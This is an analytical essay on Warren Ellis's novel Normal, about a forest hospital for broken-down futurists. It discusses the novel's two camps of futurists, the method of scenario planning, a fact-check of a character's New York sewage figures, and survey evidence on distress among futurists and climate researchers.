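# Warren Ellis's novel Normal and its portrait of professional futurists

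## The book, its setting and the work futurists do

*Normal* is a short novel by the English writer Warren Ellis about people who study the future for a living and have broken down under the work. It takes place at Normal Head, a fictional research station and hospital in a forest near the Oregon coast, where employers send futurists who can no longer function. The plot is a locked-room mystery in which a patient vanishes overnight and a new arrival, Adam Dearden, tries to find out how. Most of the book is conversation, though, and Niall Alexander (2016), in *The Man Who Wasn't There*, complained that this "barbed banter" did little for the story. That may be a fair complaint about a thriller, but the conversation is also why the book works as a portrait of a profession, since the patients mostly talk about their jobs.

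Ellis made his name in comics, above all with *Transmetropolitan*, a series about a journalist in a future city, and he has written prose thrillers such as *Gun Machine*. He also speaks at technology conferences two or three times a year, and in *WARREN ELLIS* (Freeman, 2016) he calls himself a "faux-futurist" in that role. When the journalist Laurie Penny asked him in *Reframing Future Shock* (2016) whether he was a futurist, he said no, because futurists get time to think about things in depth and he is "just a working writer".

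### Forecasts and scenarios

A futurist is someone paid by a government, company, charity or university to study possible futures. The profession is usually called strategic foresight, which means exploring several possible futures so that an organisation can prepare for them. This is mostly not prediction, though outsiders tend to assume it is.

Suppose a coastal city has to decide whether to build a higher sea wall. It could ask for a forecast, which states what will happen by a given time, or how likely it is. Say its engineers estimate a 1% chance each year of a flood that tops the present wall. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one such flood in thirty years is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. The city can multiply that by the damage a flood would do and compare the result with the cost of the wall.

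This calculation is useful, but it depends entirely on the 1% figure. If rising seas raise the true figure to 2%, the thirty-year chance goes up to about 45%, and a wall that looked like a waste of money may look cheap. The calculation also leaves out who will be living behind the wall by then and whether anyone will still be paying to maintain it.

A scenario is a worked-out description of one possible future, which planners use to test their plans and do not offer as a prediction. A futurist working for the same city might write four of them:

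- The sea rises slowly while the population grows, so that more people live on low ground each year.
- After two bad winters insurers stop covering the waterfront, the richer owners leave, and the city loses the taxes that were going to pay for the wall.
- The wall holds, but a storm knocks out the pumps and the water comes up through the drains.
- Nothing much happens for forty years and voters lose interest in flood defences.

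The planners don't have to predict which of these scenarios will come true. They test each proposed defence against all four and look for where it fails. A very high wall, for example, does nothing about the drains. If the planners instead moved the pumps uphill and built a lower wall on foundations wide enough to support a later extension, that might not be the best choice in any single scenario, but it might avoid disaster in all of them.

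Forecasting and scenario writing depend on each other. Someone writing scenarios for a port will start from forecasts of sea level, and a city that can afford only one sea wall will eventually want some idea of how likely each scenario is. Scenarios are harder to test than forecasts. Later events can show that a forecast was wrong, or at least badly calibrated, but they can hardly refute a story that nobody offered as a prediction. Clients therefore have difficulty judging whether a futurist who writes persuasive scenarios is good at the job.

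In 2016 Ellis gave a talk at a *New Scientist* event, which he later printed in his newsletter as *It's A Living* (Ellis, 2022). He argued that science fiction should not try to predict "the single true future" but should look at "ten thousand possibilities at once", trying each one out in a story. His example was the Great Storm of 1987, which forecasters had misjudged. It hit England with winds of 122 mph, killed some twenty people and left a two-foot drift of sand against his front door.

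One missed storm is a decent argument against relying on a single forecast, but not much of one against forecasting in general. Ellis is also a little hard on futurists when he describes single prediction as "the stuff of futurism" and reserves the many possibilities for novelists. Strategic foresight consists mostly of testing plans against several imagined futures.

### From a talk in Berlin to a weekly serial

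In a bookshop conversation with the novelist Robin Sloan, which their publisher printed as *The World on Fire* (Ellis and Sloan), Ellis traced the idea for the novel to a talk he gave in Berlin on the future of the city. The event put him among urban futurists, where he saw how they worked and where they failed. He had been going to such events for years, had got to know many people in the field, and had noticed that the work wore them down. That led him, he said, to the idea of a rest home for futurists. He expected such people to talk in long monologues, which he thought would be easier and more effective in prose than in a comic.

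Ellis set the novel in Oregon partly for convenience. He had spent about a year there on and off, though he never got as far as the coast. He told the architecture writer Geoff Manaugh that the setting let him "feel the air" while he wrote a story that otherwise happens largely inside people's heads, and that a forest seemed a healthier place for a mental hospital than a desert or a warehouse. He was delighted to discover that Oregon has a real "experimental forest", and he liked that the phrase could mean either a forest for experiments or a forest made of them.

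In April 2014, more than two years before publication, the fan blog post *Warren Ellis’ NEW F**KING NOVEL, ‘NORMAL’ has been revealed* (Omega Level, 2014) described the book's retreat for futurists and a mysterious disappearance. FSG Originals, an imprint of the New York publisher Farrar, Straus and Giroux, released the first of four parts as an e-book on 12 July 2016 and the others on 19 July, 26 July and 2 August. Each part ran to about fifty pages, and the later ones cost $1.79 each, according to Boing Boing's *Warren Ellis's "Normal"* (2016). The paperback came out on 29 November.

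That was three weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election, and interviewers asked Ellis about it. INDY Week's *WARREN ELLIS*, a preview of a bookshop reading, opens with a question about whether readers have despaired of the future since the vote. The novel's premise predates the result by at least two and a half years, so any gloom in the book did not begin with Trump's win.

Ellis wanted people to read *Normal* in weekly parts on a digital device so that they would be using "the very technologies that prompted the characters' mental breakdowns", as Boing Boing reported from an interview he gave to *Wired*. The patients have lost their phones and are cut off from the internet, but readers keep receiving messages as they read about the patients' attempts to recover. Readers also have a week between parts to go back to the ordinary flow of news, which the patients cannot do. The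 digital edition included multimedia extras meant to put readers in the patients' frame of mind, which the writer at INDY Week thought "a funny thing to do on a computer".

Ellis also had more practical reasons. He said that American comics publishers "pretend to have a heart attack" when someone proposes a weekly serial, and that everything gets easier when there are only words to move around. Years of writing comics had also taught him to work in instalments of equal length. He accepted that the audience for digital fiction is limited and that many people would wait for the paperback, where the device has no effect.

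The serial is not a sermon against screens. When Freeman asked Ellis whether he might benefit from a rest in the woods without technology, Ellis replied, "If you take my phone away I will cut you." He said the internet has volume controls and off switches, and that he uses them every day. The patients in the serial have reached the point where other people operate those controls for them.

### Adam Dearden arrives

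The novel opens in the intake hall of Normal Head, where a woman in her fifties whom the staff call the Professor is threatening a nurse with a toothbrush she has badly whittled into a point. She demands the entire internet, immediately. She has not seen a picture of a cat in six weeks. The nurse reminds her that she and her employer both agreed to her stay and that she signed the forms. She replies that the forms would never stand up in court because she is clearly insane, since she is threatening his life with a toothbrush. Then she gives up, sorry to have spoiled things, and asks whether she can have all of the drugs.

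The scene is a joke, but it also explains the rules. Patients may not have mobile phones or use social media, and even the doctor takes notes in pencil. Only patients who have shown themselves "relatively sensible", in Alexander's phrase, may go online. They do so in Staging, a group of small modular houses across from the main building, where patients judged well enough live and work before they return to the world. Some have been there for years: "Sane enough to be useful, never quite safe to leave." Everyone else has board games, DVDs and the trees outside.

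Adam, dazed by sedatives and antipsychotics, watches the toothbrush incident. In the opening pages, which BingeBooks' *Normal* reprints, he travels by private jet to Portland and then by car towards the coast. He laughs at the snow on Mount Hood, because it is summer and he takes the mountain for a badly painted backdrop. When the car stops, a very large nurse takes five minutes to pry him, screaming, out of it.

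The forest covers thirteen thousand acres. In the novel it is both a United States Forest Service experimental forest and a UNESCO biosphere reserve, and armed guards staff the gate. The station is a horseshoe-shaped Brutalist building on top of Normal Station, a resort town that an estate agent from Iowa founded in 1910. Three years later the town's newspaper reported that he had gone "violently insane" and run into the forest to escape "the terrible lights of Normal". The hospital opened in 1974. Cameras cover the corridors and grounds but not the bedrooms. They have no connection to the outside, and their footage is deleted after forty-eight hours, for the sake of patients who fell ill after working around surveillance for too long.

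Adam hears much of this history from a patient who sits with him on the patio after he bursts into tears in the hall. She also tells him that she has been in Staging for a couple of months, but when an orderly comes over to move her along, it turns out that she has only been "practicing" for when she gets there. Adam has been seeing things that do not exist, so neither of them is a reliable guide to Normal Head.

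The people he meets or hears about that day, and two who matter later, are these:

- Lela Charron, the woman on the patio, is an urbanist, someone who studies and plans the future of cities. She avoids touching people.
- Clough is a patient from the north of England in a ruined grey suit. He is happy that nobody can phone him, and he tells Adam that Lela once ate someone.
- Dickson is the soft-spoken young orderly who interrupts them both.
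- Dr. Murgu conducts Adam's first interview with a fresh cut over her eyebrow and blood on her blouse from earlier in the day.
- Mr. Mansfield, the patient who will vanish, wears a heavy black coat and speaks to nobody.
- The Director runs the hospital.
- Bulat, another patient, shares "an intelligence and a pronoun" with the microbes in her gut, as the novelist Lauren Beukes (2016), in *Weirdness of the Now*, puts it.

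Reviewers contradict one another about what Adam did for a living. J. David Osborne, in World Literature Today's *Normal by Warren Ellis*, says he developed drone technology that outgrew his control. The unsigned review in Publishers Weekly, *Normal* (2016), describes him as one of the people monitoring a worldwide surveillance system. The publisher's summary, FSG Originals' *Normal*, and the BookPage reviewer both call him a "foresight strategist", the novel's term for a futurist on the civil side of the profession.

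The opening pages support the publisher's description. A wide aisle divides the patio between the profession's two camps, and Adam is sitting on the civil side when Lela points across it and calls the others "the other side". Dr. Murgu says Adam's "institute" contacted the hospital, which sounds more like a university or a charity than a security company. Adam could still have worked for the other camp earlier, and Alexander writes that he had worked on both sides. The drones and the monitoring may belong to that part of his life, but building a machine and watching its output are different jobs, so the two reviewers can't both have described his work exactly. Foresight strategist is the safest label for Adam when he arrives.

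Adam's interview with Dr. Murgu reveals that he collapsed in Rotterdam, at a conference on "coveillance", the idea that the public should watch the people who are watching them. A cheerful speaker in yellow glasses was saying that this would keep society in balance. Adam calls him a "solutionist", someone who believes that social problems are technical problems which experts can solve. Adam lost his temper, upset a lot of people and began to cry. The trouble had started earlier, in Windhoek, the capital of Namibia, where he was present during a riot. He can barely say the city's name, and Ellis doesn't tell the reader what happened there until the end of the book.

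Before the interview ends, Adam admits that he may have hallucinated a man in a black coat among the trees. The doctor tells him that the man was Mr. Mansfield, who has been at Normal Head for a few days and has not yet let anyone interview him.

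## Two camps of futurists and the people who pay them

Lela Charron tells Adam that the aisle between the plastic tables on the patio is a "professional demarcation". Her half is for foresight strategists, who work for non-profits, charities, universities and design companies. The other half is for strategic forecasters, who work for global security groups and corporate think tanks. She calls the two halves "the civil stuff" and "spook stuff", a spook being a spy. She places Mr. Mansfield among the forecasters, though she has never seen him speak to anybody and has no idea who employs him. Her explanation is enough for Adam, and it takes up only a few lines in the chapters reprinted as *Warren Ellis' Normal* on the website of the writing guide *Wonderbook*.

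The summary from FSG Originals describes what each camp studies. Foresight strategists think about smart cities, which run on networks of sensors, and geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate, as they look for ways to "evade Our Coming Doom". Strategic forecasters think about geopolitical upheaval and drone warfare, and about ways to "prepare clients" for the same doom. Both camps expect a disaster, but the forecasters are trying to protect their paying clients, while the strategists want to spare everyone.

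The city with the sea wall shows how much this can matter. It faced a 26% chance of a serious flood over thirty years. If one such flood would do $1 billion of damage, and a property company owns a tenth of what it would destroy, the expected loss is $260 million for the city as a whole and $26 million for the company, ignoring the chance of a second flood.

A foresight strategist advising the city asks how to make the flood less likely or less harmful. If better defences cut the chance to 5%, the expected loss falls to $50 million for the city and $5 million for the company. A strategic forecaster advising the company asks how the company can avoid its share, and the cheapest answer may be to sell the buildings before anyone else worries about them. Selling cuts the company's expected loss to zero but leaves the city's at $260 million, because somebody else now owns the buildings. If other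 owners also sell, the city may lose the taxes it needed for the defences.

Some preparation is less selfish. If the company stayed and moved its electrical equipment upstairs, it would reduce its own losses without increasing anyone else's.

Reviewers have distinguished the two camps in other ways. The Kirkus Reviews critic describes the strategists as people who see the glass as half full, and the forecasters as people who think the water has dried up and the glass is in pieces. That doesn't fit the patients very well, since Adam and Lela are both strategists and neither has much hope. Clay Snellgrove (2016), in Killer Nashville, calls the forecasters "the hired guns of corporations", which is closer, although the strategists are hired too.

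The employers also don't divide neatly between the two camps. Design companies exist to make money, yet Lela puts them on the civil side. She doesn't mention governments. In his conversation with Sloan, Ellis put governments with corporations in the second camp, but Lela herself has worked for city authorities. It is easier to tell the camps apart by what clients want from the work than by what kind of organisation they are.

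### Who pays for Normal Head

Foundations and multinationals pay for the hospital together. Ellis gives the reason: "Most of their human probes needed it, one way or another, in the end." Calling futurists "probes" likens them to instruments that people send where they would rather not go themselves. The phrase suggests that employers on both sides know the work will probably break the people who do it, and have budgeted for their treatment.

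The people who pay the futurists also have an investment to protect. Lela explains the cameras in the grounds by saying that many patients are "humans with significant dollar value attached to them". She thinks a long stay in Staging is "not a bad arrangement" for some of them. It would also suit an employer if a futurist who can never safely go home can still be useful.

The shared funding makes it harder to think of the civil camp's employers as the kind ones. A foundation may want to save a city while a security company wants to protect a client from that city's collapse, but both know what the job does to their staff. They have chosen to share the cost of a hospital, and the opening chapters give no sign that either has considered changing the job.

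Adam is in a good position to notice this because, as Alexander reads him, he has worked in both camps. Snellgrove is more cautious and says only that Adam's "blurry past seems to include interaction" with both. The Publishers Weekly review says his surveillance work was meant to avert a financially ruinous cataclysm, which would mean he used a spy's equipment for a strategist's purpose. His history also helps the plot. The missing man is a forecaster and most of the patients Adam has met are not, so somebody has to get the two camps talking. Beukes describes Adam's task as trying "to unite the factions".

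### The woman at Downing Street

Ellis had met people from both camps, sometimes at the same table. He sat with both at Downing Street, the British prime minister's official address, where a "tech ambassador" was trying to organise an expo. Ellis was fiddling with an e-cigarette when a woman started talking to him about it. He told Sloan that the organiser hurried over afterwards to find out what she had wanted.

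The organiser explained that the woman now worked for a "spooky Palantir-style" security corporation. (Palantir is an American company that sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies.) Before that, she had worked at the Foreign Office. She would spend six months in a country and move on, and then the country would "inevitably collapse in flames". Ellis decided from "the trail of dead behind her" that she was a spook futurist.

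It is a good story, but probably an exaggerated one. Even if every country did collapse, that wouldn't show that she had anything to do with it, because a foreign ministry that wants warning of a crisis will send its best observers to the countries already in most danger of collapse. The anecdote does show how easily someone can take the same skills from government to a private company, much as Adam seems to have moved from one camp to the other.

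Sloan later asked Ellis to choose between foresight strategy and strategic forecasting, and he chose foresight strategy without giving a reason. The question came in a quick-fire round that also had him choosing between New York and Los Angeles, so his answer is weak evidence of his views. It fits his description of the first camp's work as "openly more benign or at least softer and cuddlier", though "at least" qualifies his claim that the work is benign.

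His jokes lean the other way. In the summer of 2016, when Penny asked where his hope for the future came from, he said it was "disaster planning and forward escape" for now, and that he hoped to buy a bunker or a castle for his daughter and her friends. Two weeks later Beukes asked if there was room for her in the bunker. His reply, "Depends. What can you offer?", resembles the strategic forecasters' business model.

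### What real futurists call the work

The organiser at Downing Street said the woman worked in "strategic foresight". In the novel, foresight belongs to the other camp, but in real life foresight and forecasting are names for methods, and any client can pay for either.

Madeline Ashby, a novelist and futurist, describes the job in an essay for the RSA, the Royal Society of Arts in London. She calls herself a strategic foresight consultant and says her task is to help people have "a fearless conversation about multiple futures". She collects signs of change, runs workshops and develops scenarios. Because she also writes fiction, clients usually come to her for a story about one particular future. They have asked for a nuclear exchange affecting the Eastern seaboard, the end of antibiotics, and an attack on the infrastructure of a smart city. Lela would have trouble placing the writer of that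 last story in either camp, because smart cities are a subject for strategists and war is one for forecasters. The line introducing Ashby's essay calls her work "strategic forecasting", so the RSA's editors don't distinguish between the two terms.

The oil company Shell fits the novel's labels even less neatly. Ashby writes that Pierre Wack used scenarios there in the 1970s and helped the company avoid the worst of the oil shock. Preparing a multinational for geopolitical upheaval would put Wack firmly among the spooks, but he did it with scenarios, the central method of foresight.

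Universities, governments and companies now draw on much the same set of methods. Townend, Baden and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipating futures*, brought together academics from across the University of Southampton to compare them, and heard about the business side from a former head of Shell's scenario team. Many governments have foresight teams, they write, and companies increasingly practise "corporate foresight". Two of the methods they describe come close to the aims of Ellis's camps:

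- Backcasting starts from an outcome that people want and works backwards to what would have to happen first. This would suit a foresight strategist.
- Risk assessment estimates how likely a hazard is and what it would do, mainly so that somebody can manage the crisis. This would suit a strategic forecaster.

Even here the match is loose, because planners can also backcast from a disaster they want to avoid, such as a pandemic, and a city council needs risk assessments as much as a bank does.

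Job titles don't help either. The Atlantic Council's *War Stories from the Future* (2015), a fiction collection from a security think tank, credits one of the council's directors with encouraging "foresight about the future of international security", but Lela would call these people forecasters. The software company Autodesk has a Strategic Foresight team, and one of its members reviewed the novel on the company blog (AliveInTheLab, 2020, *Book Review*). That title fits Lela's scheme better, if a maker of design software counts as a design company. The science fiction journal Vector (2023) lists strategic foresight, forecasting and wargaming together as parts of futures studies.

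Ellis knew the field well enough to be aware of all this. The labels "foresight strategist" and "strategic forecaster" are nearly the same two words in reverse order, and may be partly a joke about how hard it is for outsiders to tell the camps apart.

### A "useless fake profession"

Ellis is rude about both camps in the novel. The Director, whose hospital depends on futurists breaking down, calls theirs a "useless fake profession". Another character attends conferences for a living and takes notes on whatever secrets the drunken guests let slip. Sloan suggested that Ellis had probably done the same a few times, and Ellis didn't deny it. The joke depends on futurists' bar talk being worth more than the speeches they have just given.

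Penny suggested that the book was an elegy for cyberpunk, the science fiction of hackers and powerful corporations. Ellis replied that cyberpunk was dead by 1990, but that one could see *Normal* as the funeral of the techno-thriller. He called the techno-thriller "solutionist fiction", because its experts are "hyper-competent" and each works in a "silo of excellence". The same solutionism set Adam off in Rotterdam. *Normal* would then be the act that such thrillers leave out, in which the heroes lie in a distant hospital, drugged and crying, and "nothing they did ever mattered".

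Ellis offered this as one possible reading. His publisher evidently preferred another, since it markets the book on the FSG Originals page as a "smart, tight, provocative techno-thriller". The patients still believe in solutions. Osborne notes that one thinks a return to feudalism would fix society, and another thinks closer contact with gut microbes would.

Ellis's satire is aimed at the way futurism is sold, not at technology or cities. He told Penny that futurism is "as marketed as anything else". When Manaugh brought up the book's mockery of high-tech urban fixes and asked whether humans had evolved for city life, Ellis defended cities. He said that people were gathering in Sweden to process and store fish more than nine thousand years ago, and that it is hard to argue we aren't in some way built to live together.

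He has done some of the selling himself. In *A Cunning Plan*, Ellis (2014) set out to persuade the audience at a technology conference that strategic foresight, fictional futurism and English rural magic are "all pretty much the same thing". He told Freeman that he doesn't think he wins anyone over at such events.

Whether the Director is right depends on what counts as useful. Ashby argues that people in power often get good warnings and ignore them. In December 2022 Southwest Airlines cancelled almost 17,000 flights and lost at least $725 million, largely because its scheduling software was out of date. Union leaders had been warning about this for years. The case shows that people can see trouble coming, but it doesn't do much to show that futurists are useful, because the people who foresaw this failure worked with the airline's systems and needed no training in foresight. Townend and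 colleagues concede that formal methods often fail to anticipate key events, and that connecting futures work to decisions "remains a challenge". "Useless" is too strong, but a futurist's advice may do little good if clients never act on it.

### Whether the aisle marks a real difference

A critic at the *Los Angeles Times* objected that the two camps are a distinction without a difference. Much in the novel supports this. Looking across the patio, Adam thinks that "they were all futurists". Both camps suffer from the same illness in the same building, and their employers share the cost. BookPage's *Pushed to the brink* (2016) quotes one patient telling the others, "We've all been sent mad by grief." Osborne found that all the patients sound like Ellis. If he is right, a reader who forgot where each patient sits would have trouble telling the camps apart from the dialogue alone.

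But the illness and the funding are weak evidence about what the work is for. The same clients can pay for work with different purposes, and a surgeon and a soldier may both come home from a war unable to sleep even though they did different jobs. The shared hospital shows that dwelling on disaster does similar harm to people whatever their reasons for doing it.

The two camps differ in their clients and aims, and the difference shows mostly outside the hospital. In the flood example, both advisers could start from the same 26% and be equally distressed by it. One reduces what the city stands to lose by $210 million, while the other moves a client out of the way and leaves the danger unchanged for anyone still living behind the wall.

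The critic does have a point about the novel's storytelling. Ellis explains the division in a few lines on the patio and then shows very little of either camp at work, because by the time readers meet his futurists, none of them can do their jobs any more and the two camps are most alike.

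## Lela Charron and the cost of thinking about catastrophe

Lela Charron can no longer do her job. Soon after Adam arrives, she tells him what it is like to think about cities all day, and she keeps going after he tells her she can stop. Ellis read the speech aloud at the *New Scientist* event in 2016, with most of the swearing taken out.

Lela begins by describing cities as "machines for living in", roughly the architect Le Corbusier's phrase for houses. As the data pile up, she says, an urbanist starts to see the city as "a suit of armour to survive in". Hospitals have replaced the walls and earthworks that cities used to have, and people in what she calls a basic Western city live longer because care is close by. The city therefore fills up with old people who have to stay near their doctors. Lela doesn't say so, but this means that the better a city protects its residents, the more frail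 people it will hold when that protection fails.

Charron once spent six months tracking sewage through the pipes of five major cities, because the way a city moves its waste affects how many people can live there and how clean the water is. She gave her data to the authorities who had hired her, but she doesn't make the decisions. She can only bury officials in reports "until they have no choice but to do the right thing", and they still don't do it, because the problem is too big for anyone to hold in their head.

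She uses New York as her example. The city has to pump out enormous amounts of water every day to avoid drowning "in its own piss and bathwater", and Hurricane Sandy knocked out much of the machinery in 2012. She expects a future of cities full of ageing people, huddled against hospitals and waiting for the next big storm. She then goes on to an "infinite black dot" that contains "the crushed remains of the species".

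Nothing about New York's drains supports that last step. Lela has only one scenario left, but a planner testing sea defences needs several, including some in which not much happens.

She is amazed that people pay for this. "It's like we're the sin-eaters for the entire culture," she says. In a folk custom of Wales and the English border counties, a family paid a poor person, the sin-eater, to eat a meal beside a corpse and so take on the dead person's sins, which left the family with nothing more to do about them. The comparison suits Lela's complaint that the authorities seem to think paying somebody to look at a problem has dealt with it. She ends by telling Adam to stop looking for a nurse, because she is fine and is going back to work.

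### Her New York figures

Lela says that New York pumps more than 13 million gallons of water a day just to keep the subway running. This is about right. The New York Sun's *Inside the MTA’s Fight Against Subway Flooding* gives 13 million gallons for a dry day, moved by some 700 pumps. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway, puts a typical day's pumping at 14 million gallons in its passenger guide, *Heavy rain and other flood events*, but at 10 million in a document on climate change. In July 2025, the MTA's chairman also gave 10 million for a dry day, according to the engineering magazine ENR.

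These figures cover the whole subway system. Lela ends her list of pumps with "just on Manhattan", which can't apply to the subway figure, since the trains also serve Brooklyn, Queens and the Bronx.

Her figure for Hurricane Sandy is much less reliable. She says the storm released ten billion gallons of raw sewage "into the city and the surrounding waters". *Sewage Overflows From Hurricane Sandy* (Kenward, Yawitz and Raja, 2013), a report for the research group Climate Central, counts about 10.9 billion gallons in reported spills across eight states and Washington, D.C. New York State and New Jersey account for 10.2 billion of that, so Lela's number is about right if "the surrounding waters" include New Jersey's. But only a third of the total was raw sewage. The rest had gone through at least some filtering, and the spills went on for weeks.

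The city's own share was far smaller than ten billion gallons. New York State accounted for about 5.16 billion gallons of the total, and two plants outside the city, on Long Island and in Yonkers, released about 3.55 billion of that, which leaves at most 1.6 billion for New York City. By Lela's own estimate, the five boroughs process more than a billion gallons a day, so the city spilled at most about a day and a half's worth of sewage.

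She is also a little unfair to the authorities. After Sandy, state officials put the cost of repairing New York's treatment plants at nearly $2 billion, and New Jersey planned to spend $1.7 billion, on top of repairs, to make its system more resilient. The MTA has a $700 million programme to protect the subway from flash floods, but ENR reports that the programme's success depends partly on a $30 billion upgrade of the city's sewers, which will take decades. Lela blames official inaction on the limits of the human mind, but split responsibilities and a bill of that size would explain much of it.

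### Whether the patients are mouthpieces

It is hard to tell whether the exaggeration about Sandy is Lela's or Ellis's. Some critics see no difference between the characters and their author. Alexander, in *The Man Who Wasn't There*, called the characters "mostly mouthpieces" and complained that Ellis puts every one of them to work "rather than letting them be people". He also thought there were too many of them for such a short book. Osborne made a similar objection in *World Literature Today* but enjoyed the result. He wrote that all of Ellis's books "consist of the author talking to himself", and that *Normal* fails as a novel but works "spectacularly well as a collection of ideas".

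Ellis told Sloan that futurists are "hyper-verbal people", so a book about them would inevitably contain a lot of monologues. He told Freeman that he often writes about a subject to find out what he thinks of it, using characters as "alternate angles on a thing". He added that almost none of them is him.

The *New Scientist* talk gives him some support. After reading Lela's speech, which describes a single future with everybody dead, Ellis went on to argue against predicting a single future, so she would be a poor mouthpiece for him. But he also said of her state of mind that "this is where we all start", and she swears and jokes much as he does in interviews. The critics have a case about how the patients sound, but Lela at least doesn't share all of Ellis's opinions.

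### Abyss gaze and its possible causes

Ellis calls Lela's condition "abyss gaze", which is not a medical diagnosis. In the talk he applied the term to people who have stared into the abyss so long that "it starts looking into you", an image from the philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche. When Penny asked him about calling people "broken" rather than "mad", he said that mad people can often carry on in society without harming anyone. His futurists can't carry on, because they have stopped talking to people or are crying all the time. The novel contains jokes, but a friend of Adam's has died by suicide.

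The book and the interviews suggest four causes, which people tend to run together:

- The content of the work may be enough. Ellis told Sloan that if your job is "staring at the end of the world all day", it eventually gets hard to get up in the morning.
- The futurist may suffer from having no power to act. This is Lela's complaint, and Alexander sees the same frustration in Adam.
- Constant connection may wear people out whatever they are reading. Boing Boing describes abyss gaze as a depression that overtakes people who plug themselves into the digital world around the clock.
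- The job may attract people who would have become ill anyway. Penny wanted to know whether the work or the personality type was to blame, and Ellis never quite answered.

Each cause would need a different treatment. Normal Head takes away patients' devices, which should help if being connected is the problem. Losing her devices would do little for Lela, who will go back to the same clients with the same reports.

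When Beukes asked Ellis if he had ever experienced abyss gaze, he replied, "I feel great." He was frightened for his daughter and for his own old age, but the worse things got, the more energy he had. He told Freeman that he is "boringly neurotypical", so he may have the right temperament, though his habit of switching the internet off may help too. He also has no client who ignores his reports. Unlike Lela, who has failed at her job if the city floods, a novelist who imagines the flood only has to finish the book.

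### Eighteen months and future shock

Ellis was most specific about people who work in climate foresight. He told Sloan that they can do it successfully "for like eighteen months at a go", and then somebody has to give them a lot of Valium and put them to bed for six months. He had told Penny much the same thing a few months earlier, but with Prozac instead of Valium. The only source he gave was the people he had met.

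Taken literally, the claim implies a two-year cycle, with a quarter of all climate foresight workers off sick at any moment. Employers seem unlikely to put up with this for long, even if they had a hospital like the one in the novel. Ellis may well have met several people who had collapsed in this way, but he would have been more likely to remember them than the ones who hadn't.

Ellis described abyss gaze to Penny as another way of framing "future shock", the idea the American writers Alvin and Heidi Toffler made famous in 1970. As Ellis summarised it, the future would arrive so fast that some people could not adapt and would live in continual psychological trauma. He thought the Tofflers were wrong. He said humans are highly adaptive and can handle any amount of novelty, but "it gets tiring". When Penny asked whether he was tired, he said he always was, because he was 48, and she called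 that a cop-out.

He returned to the subject with Manaugh, complaining that "we distrust our own adaptive nature". But his theory explains why people get tired better than why they end up at Normal Head, since tired people usually need a holiday rather than a locked ward. The patients' jobs may explain the difference, because most people can ignore the news for a week, but a climate forecaster has to keep paying attention for work.

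### Dan Hon and Jamais Cascio

The technologist Dan Hon wrote about the first instalment in his newsletter issue *Change will continue to accelerate until morale improves* (2016). He didn't claim to be a futurist, though he felt some kinship with the civil camp, and he was working at the time on how a very large government runs its technology. He wrote that the book "cut a bit close to the bone". He had been through intensive outpatient treatment for anxiety and depression, with therapy every weekday.

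The people who recommended the treatment told Hon it would help to be somewhere the phone didn't ring. He replied that nobody's phone rings any more, and that his trouble was the notifications. So he signed out of everything, deleted his social media and switched the phone off. After a while, he says, "it was OK". He depended on other people to drive him around and remind him where to be. Then he had to do art therapy, which he describes as the true horror.

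His account fits the idea that constant connection does the damage. But he had also stopped working, started daily therapy and begun new drugs, so he could not have known which change helped. He noticed, too, that everybody in his therapy group had a smartphone and nobody else had his problem with it.

Jamais Cascio, a climate futurist in California, had been in the job for 25 years when he spoke to InsideHook for *Can Thinking About the Apocalypse Help Us Cope With COVID-19?* (2020). He described grief for futures that had seemed possible fifteen years earlier but no longer did. "It's the end of the future worlds we hoped to have," he said. The title of an interview with him in The Believer quotes him wishing that climate change deniers were right.

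This is close to Lela's state of mind, but Cascio was still working. He said that what helped him, "aside from cat videos and whiskey", was history. He keeps hundreds of photographs from his grandfather's army division in the Second World War, and a favourite shows women in Paris doing laundry in the rubble of a bombed railway station. (The Professor with the toothbrush would at least agree with him about the cats.)

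Cascio also sees the purpose of the job differently. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he argues that people find it easy to imagine a happy future going wrong and hard to imagine a disastrous one getting better. He thinks a futurist should make better futures easier to accept, a role he calls "civilizational therapist". Unlike a sin-eater, who takes the horror away so that nobody else has to look at it, a therapist expects the client to do some of the work.

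Other futurists take precautions. Vanessa Mason of the Institute for the Future told InsideHook that she and her colleagues prepare for workshops by looking at how people got through earlier upheavals. In the institute's collection of practitioners' views, Daria Lamb recommends doing the work in a community, because other people can see good futures when "your view is clouded by pessimism". Lela, in her speech, sounds like someone who has been doing the work alone.

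### What surveys have found

For Ipsos' *Portrait of a Futurist* (2025), the polling company put questions from its survey of 50,237 adults around the world to 126 futurists. It recruited them partly through a professional network, the Global Futures Society. These are the shares who agreed with each statement:

| Statement | Futurists | General public |
|---|---|---|
| I am happy | 91% | 76% |
| I am optimistic about myself and my family | 84% | 67% |
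| I am optimistic about the world in general | 24% | 31% |
| It's too late to do anything about climate change | 16% | 34% |
| The world today is changing too fast | 56% | 83% |
| I wish I could slow down the pace of my life | 63% | 66% |

The futurists were gloomier than other people about the world but happier in themselves. This fits poorly with the publisher's warning on NetGalley that anyone good at the work can't do it for long before "depression sets in". The last two rows fit Ellis's argument with the Tofflers fairly well, though. Futurists were much less bothered than other people by the speed of change, but almost as likely to want a slower life.

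The survey is limited evidence, because happy members of a professional network are more likely to answer it than someone who has just taken to bed for six months.

Ellis's claim was about climate foresight in particular, and the closest group psychologists have studied is climate researchers. *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* (Calabria and Marks, 2024) covers about twenty publications on them, several of which were commentaries without new data. In a 2021 survey of authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, 61% reported anxiety, grief or distress over climate change, and 21% felt it frequently. Only 92 of the 233 scientists approached replied, so the share among all 233 could be anywhere from 24%, if none of the others felt any distress, to 85%, if all of them did.

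A larger and more recent study from Chile, *Climate change anxiety in the scientific community* (Sapiains, Azócar and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 249 climate researchers online. About 47% said they felt distress about climate change frequently or every day. But when respondents rated specific symptoms on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), the average was only 1.94, and fewer than 4% said their worries always or almost always interfered with work or study. Distress is common in this group, but the kind of collapse Ellis describes looks rare, at least among people well enough to answer the survey.

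Neither study supports the eighteen-month figure. In Chile, researchers with more than ten years in the field were less anxious than those with under two (1.70 against 1.98), and their ability to function didn't differ by length of service. People may learn to cope, those who couldn't may have left, or older people may have been calmer to begin with. A survey taken at a single moment can't separate these explanations. Calabria and Marks report some evidence of the opposite trend. Scientists who wrote twice to a project collecting their feelings about climate change mentioned fear and anger more often the second time. To test Ellis's number, somebody would have to follow new recruits from their first day and record who stopped working and when.

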